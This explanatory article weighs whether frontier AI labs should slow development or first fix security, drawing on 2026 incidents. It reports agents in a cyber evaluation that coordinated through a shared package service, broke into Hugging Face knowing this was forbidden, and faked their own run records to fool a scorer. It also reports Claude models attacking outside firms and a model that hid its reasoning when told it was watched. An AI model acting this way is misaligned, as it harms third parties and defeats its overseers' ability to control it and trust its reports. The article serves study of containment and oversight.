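# Whether frontier AI labs should slow down or fix their security and operations first

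## What slowing down and putting security first mean

Whether frontier AI labs should slow down, or should first repair their security and operations, became a public dispute in the second half of 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Anthropic, Meta and Google later reported break-ins by their own models, according to the list of incidents in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, concluded in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that labs must improve their models more slowly, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind voiced support. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, instead blamed faulty test environments that years-old security standards would have prevented.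 According to *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, AI safety researchers mostly saw a crisis of alignment, meaning the degree to which a model does what its developers and users intend, while security practitioners saw companies that had skipped basic precautions.

### From training to release

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and a frontier lab is a company that trains such models. Training begins with pretraining, a long stage in which a very large number of chips adjust the model's internal numbers, called model weights, until it predicts text well. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. The lab then trains the model further by scoring its attempts at tasks, such as writing a program that works. Much of this happens in training environments, which imitate a workplace with files, tools and sometimes a network.

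The result can run as a chatbot or as an agent, which pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a command line or the web. A chatbot's mistake usually has no effect until somebody reads it and acts on it, but an agent can run a mistaken command itself.

Labs run evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, both during and after training. They normally run agents being tested inside a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep whatever runs in it from reaching other systems. The sandbox is one part of containment, the set of technical barriers that limit what an agent can reach, whatever it tries to do. Some evaluations measure how well a model can attack computers. To find the upper limit of that skill, a lab may remove safeguards that the customers' version has. Business Standard reported that OpenAI had done this in the tests that led to the Hugging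 Face break-in. Without those safeguards, keeping the agent from attacking outside systems depends almost entirely on containment.

Before a new model's public release, the lab's own staff start using it, often to write code and run experiments for its successor. The risks also start before release, though outsiders tend to associate them with released products. OpenAI's agents, for example, reached Hugging Face during a test.

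### What a lab can slow, and how

A lab can slow down by delaying a model's training, internal use or public release. In November 2026, Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. OpenAI halted the public rollout of its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September. Amodei has proposed that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model internally to improve future ones, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment.

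Eli Lifland, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), estimates how much time each of these measures would gain, using a forecasting model built by his group, the AI Futures Project. The six-week delay to pretraining would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues in the meantime. If a lab kept to a 14-day waiting period throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development, that would push back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

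These figures are very uncertain and come from a group that wants a much longer stop. The group also thinks its figure of two to three days is slightly low. The order of the figures is easier to trust than their size, because a lab that delays one run keeps its researchers, chips and current models working, while a waiting period interrupts recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models, which can then do the same.

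Holding back a release neither slows a lab's research nor puts its security first. Elon Musk said research itself was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back the newest model would protect the public from its misuse, but it would not have stopped the Hugging Face break-in.

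Slowing down can also mean either pausing or pacing. A pause stops some stage of development for a period or until a condition is met. Pacing slows the growth of capabilities, without stopping it, so that safeguards can keep up. Amodei wants pacing, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable". Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. In practice the two terms overlap. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reasonably calls Anthropic's delay a pause, since it stopped one stage of the company's work, but it was also pacing for the company as a whole because other development continued.

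A lab can also slow down alone or together with its rivals. A lab acting alone needs nobody's consent but may lose its lead. Acting together removes that risk if everyone complies, but some forms of agreement between competitors raise legal problems and would need government support. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026) reports that some executives bristled at the idea that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. A slowdown may be either voluntary or required by law. A law would bind labs that don't want to slow down, but it takes time to pass.

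"Slow down" can mean anything from one lab delaying one product by two weeks to a treaty that stops large training runs worldwide. Objections to the treaty, such as that China would cheat, don't apply to the two-week delay.

### Three kinds of security work

"Security" is just as vague. One meaning is protecting the model weights from theft by outsiders or by an employee working for them. A thief would have a copy that the lab could neither monitor nor switch off.

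Containment, by contrast, means stopping the lab's own agent from reaching systems outside its task. Examples include a sandbox with no internet access and a monitor that halts an agent when it starts probing someone else's server. Alignment is separate because it concerns what the agent tries to do.

The remaining job is to keep production systems, the services that customers and staff depend on, running reliably. Even without an attacker, a careless configuration change can take a service down or allow access that everyone believed was blocked. The remedy is operational discipline, which means reviewing changes, monitoring systems, answering alerts and stopping work when something is wrong.

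All this work draws on the same engineers and many of the same tools. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). But a lab that does one of these jobs well can still fail at another. For example, it might protect its weights from every intelligence service and still give an agent it is testing a working internet connection.

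The distinction matters for judging what a lab has done. The break-ins of 2026 were failures of containment. Anthropic's training pauses that summer addressed containment. The company told Axios that it wanted time to deploy real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes. But in the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says that the six-week delay in November was primarily for the security of the weights and the quality of the model's alignment.

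### Three readings of "security first"

The security-first argument can mean that labs should fix their security instead of slowing down. On this reading, the break-ins came from neglect, which has known fixes, and the growth of capabilities is irrelevant. Thallam's diagnosis fits this reading well, and Thallam's proposed remedy, an incident reporting system set up by Congress, would not change the pace of training. The argument then depends on whether the known fixes are enough. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view* agrees that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but argues that keeping control of more capable agents is still an unsolved problem.

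Putting security first can also mean making repairs before deciding whether to slow down. An escape from a badly built sandbox is poor evidence about what would happen in a good one. Labs should therefore make the ordinary repairs, see what their agents still manage to do, and then debate whether to slow down. A simpler reason for this order is that security teams already have agents running in their systems and must secure them while AI leaders debate, as Underhill (2026) points out in *AI Slowdown Debate Leaves Security Teams With a Bigger Problem*.

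Or it can mean that the lab takes its next step only when its safeguards pass a stated test. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, came close to this when he told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" and that companies should spend the extra time on preventative controls. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes a similar rule for the whole industry, under which a lab would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold.

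A hypothetical case shows how these readings differ. A lab plans to start a large training run in a week. An engineer discovers that the sandbox meant for testing the new model does not block the model's internet access, and estimates that the repair will take five weeks.

If a lab fixes its security instead of slowing down, it starts the training run on time while its engineers repair the sandbox. This may be safe, because a model in early pretraining takes no actions and the lab doesn't need the sandbox until it has an agent to put in it. The plan becomes risky if the repairs aren't finished when the first tests are due, because the lab has no rule requiring it to wait.

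The lab can't finish the repairs before it decides whether to slow down, because the run is due to start in one week and the repairs will end in five. Starting on schedule would mean choosing speed, and holding the run would be a slowdown that the lab hasn't yet decided it wants. "Fix it first, then decide" makes sense in a public debate with no deadline, but the person who has to start the run can't act on it.

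If the run can't start until the test environment is safe, it has to wait for the repairs. The repairs take five weeks and the run is one week away, so the delay is four weeks. This is a slowdown, even if everyone involved thinks of it as maintenance, and its length depends on how long the repairs take. In general, if a repair takes *r* weeks and the step that depends on it is *s* weeks away, the delay is *r* − *s* weeks, or zero if the repair finishes first. A lab that could fix its sandbox in three days would lose no time, but one that had to rebuild its whole computing cluster might lose a year.

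The length of the delay therefore depends largely on which step the condition applies to. If the first agent tests are ten weeks away, and the lab requires a safe sandbox before those tests rather than before training starts, the same five-week repair causes no delay. Weight security is harder to postpone in this way, because the weights are worth stealing well before anyone tests an agent. That would explain why Anthropic delayed pretraining itself over concerns about weight security.

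Someone also has to judge whether a lab has met a condition, and a lab that is losing ground to its rivals has a strong incentive to judge leniently. Anthropic set security "exit criteria" for each team it reassigned in the summer. Its November delay combines a date with a condition. Ortutay reported that the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. In both cases, Anthropic itself judges whether it has met the conditions, at least at first.

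People on both sides could accept such a condition and still disagree about which repairs it should require. Sandboxes, network rules and alerts would take weeks or months. If the list also includes alignment good enough for a model that no sandbox could hold, nobody can say when the repairs would be finished. Amodei believes that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes Amodei as believing that operational excellence and moderate caution will suffice, and considers that standard badly inadequate.

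### The pause letter of 2023 and the return of the question

People were calling for a stop before any of these incidents. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risks from AI, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 1,100 people had signed when the first reports appeared, including Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. By September the institute counted over 30,000 signatures. The letter's list of risks included machine-made propaganda, the automation of jobs and human obsolescence, according to The Straits Times' *To slow down or not?* The letter did not bring about a pause. Max Tegmark,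 who organised it, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop the companies, and blamed a "race to the bottom" among them.

Amodei says the idea made little sense at the time because nobody could say what a lab would do with the months it gained. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. That is a fair point about alignment research but a weaker one about security, since a lab could have spent six months of 2023 guarding its weights and building better sandboxes, and neither job requires a dangerous model to practise on. By 2026 the models were more capable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* recounts how the company's staff went from copying short snippets of code out of a chatbot to working with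 agents that write and edit entire files. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would spend the coming months working out with governments and rival companies whether a coordinated slowdown could function, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. The magazine noted that sceptics could read the company's warnings about self-improving AI as business strategy. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

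## The incidents of 2026 that both sides cite

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each of its 898 tasks gives an agent a program with a particular weakness, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. According to OpenAI's August 26 technical report, the company was testing GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which customers could already use, and a research model that it had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its products from helping with cyberattacks.

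The sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet. But agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them reach a shared internal service that stored software packages. Most of the problems came through that service.

### Warnings from May to July

On May 12 an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note in the package service asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became an improvised message board. By May 26 agents were also using the service to reach the internet. A team inside OpenAI noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access at about that time, but the activity continued through June.

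On June 26, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the package service. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning inside its research network. The responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the service as a message board and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

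A week later the agents' traffic overloaded the service and took it down. This time the responders found that agents had taken administrator control. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service without the flaw they had found, and reported the flaw to the vendor. When OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand that agents were coordinating. The research model had gone through part of its training while the first message board existed, and on July 8 its agents set up a new one. Agents were back on the internet the same day.

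Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes all this as a series of warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The June alert is the hardest to excuse because the responders had identified the right evaluation and the right service two weeks before the break-in.

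### The break-in and its discovery

Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep such models under control, later used OpenAI's records to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 of them used the new message board. By July 13, these agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

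Some agents acted as coordinators and assigned work to others. On July 10 one of them found working Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally made public, and posted them to the board. Early the next morning an agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose confidential files. Hundreds of agents then stopped their other work and joined in, and that afternoon one of them ran its own commands on a production server. Within 13 hours of that first command, agents had administrator-level access to several of the company's computing clusters.

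OpenAI reports that agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, internal network and messaging platform. They also took a private 731-megabyte file from one user's account, copied some private data into public datasets, and opened a draft change to Hugging Face's source code, which never went into use. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

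At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, including all eleven that the investigators had identified as the main coordinators. The investigators don't know why, but they suspect that some external process ended the runs, so the attack may have lost most of its force by accident. The remaining agents continued until Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13.

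Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself, with a system that uses AI models to pick out real threats from security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no tampering with the public models the company hosts. The company concluded that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack but did not know which model was behind it. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, safety filters blocked their requests because the logs were full of attack commands, so they ran a freely downloadable model on their own computers instead. Hugging Face published a fuller timeline on July 27, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* summarises it as about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, most of them on a single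 day.

OpenAI took longer to find out that it was responsible. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. Two days later another alert went off at OpenAI. Agents running a different unreleased model had penetrated the company's research infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. While investigating, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service, and on July 20 they asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked some of them in response to the intrusion into its own systems. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail because it is how OpenAI found out.

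OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the incident the next day, saying that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. This is accurate about the July 19 alert, but by then the victim had detected and ended the attack and published a notice about it. A week later, OpenAI added that its agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services.

At least two general precautions were missing. The agents all shared a service, and for a time a login, through which they could affect one another and reach the outside. OpenAI also had no firm rule requiring staff to stop a run once its agents had left their assigned bounds.

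### What the agents were after

OpenAI and Hugging Face both describe the attack as cheating. Hugging Face's engineers, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), inferred that the agent expected Hugging Face to hold the test's reference solutions. OpenAI writes that its agents looked for the solutions online instead of doing the tasks as intended. Wijk and colleagues read the agents' chains of thought (the working text that a model writes before it acts) and reached a different conclusion about what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face.

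Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags and could produce the right answer to any task. They did not submit these answers right away because the paper that introduced ExploitGym had led them to expect a scorer that would read the record of each run and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have had full marks at once. Instead, they spent the following days on schemes to fool the scorer they expected, and broke into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how that scorer worked.

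This account explains more than the simpler one, because agents that already had the answers had little reason to steal them. It also makes the episode somewhat more troubling, because much of the effort went into making false records look genuine, whereas looking up a solution is a shortcut. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' sample showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own runs, and about 7% of the records contained entries that agents had successfully faked. The fakes that the investigators found were small trials, and the reasoning behind them was always about deceiving the automated scorer, never people.

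The agents had also understood their instructions, which said to use only the specified weakness. In their reasoning, they acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task and unethical, but they joined because it would help the group. Over 90% of the agents already established on the board took part. At least one refused. A passage quoted in the comments under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong shows an agent concluding that another agent's activity was malicious and deciding to stay out of it.

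Faulty tasks gave the agents a reason to start looking for a way around the test. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has solved, and some of those are probably impossible. These 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing systems outside their task, and that such probing became more common during one training run. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded alignment failed as much as security did. The two sides dispute how much weight each failure deserves.

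### How far the outside investigation reaches

OpenAI first offered the three investigators two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. In that time they received about 1,300 records of individual runs, many millions of words long. They traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them, and estimated from this that the records covered a bit over 90% of what agents did on the main message board between July 7 and July 13. That is very good coverage for an investigation inside a private company.

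Nobody could read that much text in six days, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the attackers. They made errors that went unnoticed for some time and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The investigators say they cannot rule out that the model misled them on purpose. The counts of agents and messages are unlikely to be much affected, but the accounts of what particular agents were thinking are less reliable, and the conclusion about motive partly depends on those accounts.

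The questions limited the investigation more than the records did. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven, nearly all about the agents' behaviour. The scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the compromise extended, how training had produced the behaviour and whether OpenAI's planned repairs were adequate. The period covered ran from June 26 to July 13, though almost everything the investigators read dated from July 7 or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives only the narrower dates. The June 27 decision to let the run continue fell within the official period, but none of the seven questions covered it. The July 19 intrusion into OpenAI's own systems fell outside the period. The public has only OpenAI's account of both events.

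OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The three investigators say that, except where they note it, this removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The investigators also admit that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders influenced some of their judgement calls in drafting, though they stand by their findings. One commenter on LessWrong thought the terms were far too restrictive and wanted outside investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, by law if necessary.

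### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. It started on July 23 and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, after finding signs that Claude had reached the internet during tests. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* recounts that, out of 141,006 runs in which this could have happened, Anthropic found six in which Claude had broken into outside organisations' systems. The six runs amounted to three incidents, each with a different victim.

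The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which the agent reads a fictional scenario and has to find secret information on another machine. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* names the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and dates the earliest incident to April. An outside contractor's test environment was open to the internet when it should have been closed. Claude attacked real companies while looking for its fictional target, using what Anthropic calls basic techniques.

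The test network was open, so Claude had no elaborate barrier to overcome. Somebody should have taken the simple precaution of checking that the network was closed before starting. Anthropic says that the models had been through their normal safety training but ran without the filters and monitoring that it uses to prevent misuse in its products. No one noticed the break-ins at the time. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company told the three organisations on July 27, and that two of them had not known about the break-ins.

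On September 9 Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, which predated the other three. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered a third party's system during a cyber evaluation, again because the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. It obtained credentials and administrator access, changed settings and read personal information, according to OffSeq's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026). The model treated this as an authorised part of the test, and tried to give up the task once it recognised that it could not reach its real target. Anthropic considers this case less worrying than the other three. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the company is most concerned about the recklessness of Mythos 5.

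Anthropic's first search missed the January break-in, which stayed hidden until August, according to Ynetnews' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident*. The company then widened the search from 141,000 records to 481 million and found no more incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine. This result is only partly reassuring, because AI agents did both searches and the first missed one of the four incidents.

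### Cases at other labs, and a second one at OpenAI

Irregular, a company that runs cyber evaluations for AI labs, was the contractor in Anthropic's July cases and was also involved in the break-ins that Meta and Google reported. A single mistake in a shared test setup could affect all three labs, so these cases are weaker evidence of an industry-wide failing than three independent failures would be. Each lab was still responsible for knowing where its models were running. The Hugging Face attack is a different case. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI ran that evaluation on its own infrastructure and has said that incidents involving Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute were separate.

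OpenAI had another containment failure on September 20. During a training run, an agent got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run. This was much less serious than breaking into a company, but it happened two months after OpenAI had begun tightening the network controls around its research systems, and during ordinary training, where no one had asked the agent to attack anything.

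### A test with the internet left on

Incidents show that something can happen but give little idea of how often. The nearest thing to a measured rate comes from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. In July it ran agents through 122 cyber test runs with live internet access and safeguards off. It counted 19 actions that nobody had authorised, in 10 of the runs, or about one run in twelve.

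With the internet on, the one-in-twelve figure measures how often an agent goes beyond its task when nothing physically prevents it, not how often it would escape from a closed sandbox. With safeguards off, the rate is probably higher than it would be for the versions customers use. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, it found that the instructions and software surrounding its products could reduce this behavior more than a hundredfold. OpenAI made that measurement itself and has every reason to want its products to look safe, but even a much smaller effect would make one in twelve a poor guide to ordinary use.

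The figure is a better guide to what happens inside labs, which regularly run cyber tests with safeguards off. At one run in twelve, a lab that runs thousands of tests and leaves a network open by mistake should expect unauthorised actions. This rate is not directly comparable with Anthropic's one break-in per 23,500 runs, because Anthropic counted only break-ins, over runs in which internet access was possible, while the institute counted every unsanctioned action, over runs in which access was certain.

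### What the cases have in common, and where they differ

All the lab incidents described here happened during testing or training, not while customers were using the models. The agents attacked outsiders as a means of completing their assigned task or getting a passing score on it. The labs and victims have reported exposed credentials, copied or viewed private data, some altered settings and the cost of cleaning up. None of them has reported that an agent destroyed anything or tried to copy itself elsewhere.

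Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic recognised a break-in while it was going on. Hugging Face caught the largest one. Anthropic found its four break-ins by reviewing old records, and it found the last one about seven months late.

The incidents differed most in the barriers the agents faced. OpenAI had built a closed environment, and its agents escaped by finding previously unknown flaws in third-party software. Anthropic's agents were in an environment that was open by mistake. A security team with only the Anthropic cases to go on would conclude that the network settings should be checked. The Hugging Face case is harder to attribute to a settings mistake, though it too includes an alert that staff examined and set aside.

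The agents also differed in how they treated permission. In January, Claude Opus 4.6 mistook a real system for part of the exercise. OpenAI's agents wrote that their actions were out of bounds and went ahead. Better labelling of what belongs to a test might have stopped the first, but would have done little about the second. The cases also differed in scale. Anthropic's three July incidents involved six runs, while the attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 agents, which shared discoveries that few of them could have made alone.

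The number of known cases is a minimum. OpenAI traced the July attack to its own agents with help from Hugging Face's findings, and Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had gone public. A lab that had heard from no victim and had not searched its old records would have had nothing to disclose.

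## The argument for slowing down

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, 2026, less than eight weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. He writes that investing in safety is no longer enough and that labs must also improve their models more slowly. His first reason is that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. His second is that the break-in convinced him that more capable agents with the same faults could do far more harm.

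His argument rests on four premises:

- Capabilities are growing faster than safeguards.
- A more capable system with the same faults could soon do catastrophic damage.
- Labs would use extra time to reduce that risk.
- Labs can gain the time at a bearable price.

The disadvantages of slowing down depend mostly on what rival labs and China do in the meantime. The other premises are claims about AI systems and the research on them, and a person can accept some and reject others. A security engineer might agree that AI is advancing very quickly but still say the safeguards failed this summer because nobody had set them up properly.

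### How fast capabilities are growing

The usual measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that a model completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. Anthropic has since estimated about four months, and so has the UK AI Security Institute, which used a stricter version that counts tasks models complete 80% of the time. By all three estimates, models have improved faster since 2024 than before.

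The public figures don't show whether progress sped up again in the summer of 2026, as Amodei says it did, although they give better evidence of a speedup after 2024. In May, METR gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmark scores into a capabilities index, which rose steadily by about 14 points a year between September 2024 and September 2026. Amodei sees unreleased models and internal results, so he may know something that the public figures don't yet reflect.

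Some recent results fit his description better. In late November, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. But mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the answer, so these proofs are a poor guide to how AI will perform in work where nobody can quickly tell whether a result is right.

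Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. That is a problem for anyone who wants to regulate its pace. OpenAI has proposed one measure, the perplexity of its models during pretraining, which is roughly how badly they predict text. It has published its figures and asked other labs to do the same. Pretraining perplexity leaves out everything a model learns in later training, including most of what makes it useful as an agent.

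### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

In September Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI development work, up from under 1% in February. Mowshowitz discusses the 26% figure in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and people still supervise the work. According to Business Standard, OpenAI says fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening today, although its agents can complete some tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days.

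These figures show how much work AI does, but not how much faster AI improves as a result. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) tries to estimate that speedup. Its lead author, Tom Cunningham, works at METR, and most of his co-authors are at universities.

In the paper's model, better AI helps researchers find more efficient ways to train AI, and more efficient training produces better AI. Ideas also tend to become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which slows this loop. If the loop is strong enough, progress keeps accelerating even if the lab adds no researchers or chips. The paper calls this self-sustaining acceleration.

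Write *A* for algorithmic efficiency (how little computing power a lab needs to reach a given level of capability), *Ȧ* for the rate at which researchers improve it, and *C* for the capability of the models. The acceleration sustains itself when

ε(*Ȧ*, *A*) + ε(*Ȧ*, *C*) × ε(*C*, *A*) > 1

Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage change in the first quantity when the second rises by 1%. The term left of the plus sign describes how past progress affects further discovery without help from AI. In traditional industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, it is well below 1, which is why steady progress there takes more and more researchers. The product on the right is the AI loop. It multiplies the improvement in models from more efficient training by the speedup in discovery from better models.

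Using Epoch's index for *C*, Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate that the acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. This fits their other estimates, which imply that raising a model's score by one point takes about a 15% gain in efficiency. If the extra point then makes research 15% more productive, and that carries over in full into efficiency, the gain is enough to raise the score by another point.

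Engineers' reports of their own productivity suggest that the return since coding agents appeared has been about 9% per point, or 60% of what the loop needs to sustain itself. On the simplest reading of the model, with no bottlenecks, a gain of one point eventually brings another 0.6 points, which bring another 0.36, and so on to a total of 2.5. The process runs down, but it still more than doubles the original gain. The paper also suggests that the return has been rising, and it doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

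The 9% could easily be wrong. In a METR survey, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while the figure in Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview is roughly four times. Cunningham and colleagues themselves say such figures are hard to interpret. Better estimates would need data that only the labs have, such as how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI models, or what share of their technical advances AI produced.

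Anthropic has found no sustained twofold speed-up, even though engineers feel four times as productive. One explanation is that writing code was only part of the job. Researchers still have to run experiments, which need chips. The paper cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If a team writes its code in an hour instead of a day and then waits a week for the result, the whole cycle gets only slightly shorter. Judging which experiments are worth running may be another bottleneck. AI models already do better on some optimisation problems than people given 8 to 40 hours, but they rarely succeed at complex debugging.

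*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a similar loop and adds the delay between a capability improvement and the faster research it produces. Requiring a lab to wait before using a new model internally lengthens this delay. This fits with Lifland's estimate that waiting periods gain more time than postponing training runs does.

Amodei's claim that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen" is therefore compatible with Cunningham's finding that it isn't yet self-sustaining. The case for slowing down doesn't depend on a self-sustaining loop. The number of AI chips worldwide has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and frontier labs have been doubling or tripling their staff, so capabilities would keep rising quickly even if AI contributed nothing to research.

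### Whether safeguards are falling behind

The evidence so far covers how quickly capabilities improve, but the argument also depends on how quickly safeguards do. Safeguards have no measure equivalent to the time horizon, and nobody has published a curve showing how quickly sandboxes, monitors or alignment methods improve. The available evidence is a set of examples, some much stronger than others.

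An open test network is weak evidence that capabilities have outrun safeguards, because closing the network would have worked just as well against the models of 2026 as against earlier ones. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) gives a more worrying example from safety tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. About half the time, Astra could tell it was being tested, so good behaviour in a test may reveal little about how it behaves elsewhere. When testers told Astra someone was reading its chain of thought, it wrote down much less of its reasoning. According to Rodriguez, the testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

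In this case, improving the model made existing safeguards less effective. A lab that had changed nothing since the previous model would have become less safe, and better network settings would not have helped. Rodriguez is summarising other people's tests of a single model, but this is the kind of evidence needed to support Amodei's premise.

A slower pace would mean that models advance less while a lab is building a safeguard. Suppose that a lab needs six months to build a safeguard designed for its current models, which can handle 16-hour tasks. If the time horizon doubles every *D* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(6/*D*) in that time. With a doubling time of four months, the factor is 2^1.5, or about 2.8, so the finished safeguard would have to work on models that can handle tasks of about 45 hours. If a slowdown stretched the doubling time to eight months, the factor would be 2^0.75,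 or about 1.7, and the models would handle tasks of about 27 hours.

The example assumes that the horizon keeps growing at a steady rate and that engineers design only for today's models. Sensible engineers would design for future models too. It also assumes that a safeguard gets less reliable as horizons grow. This is plausible for a monitor that has to understand what an agent is doing, but much less plausible for a machine with no network connection.

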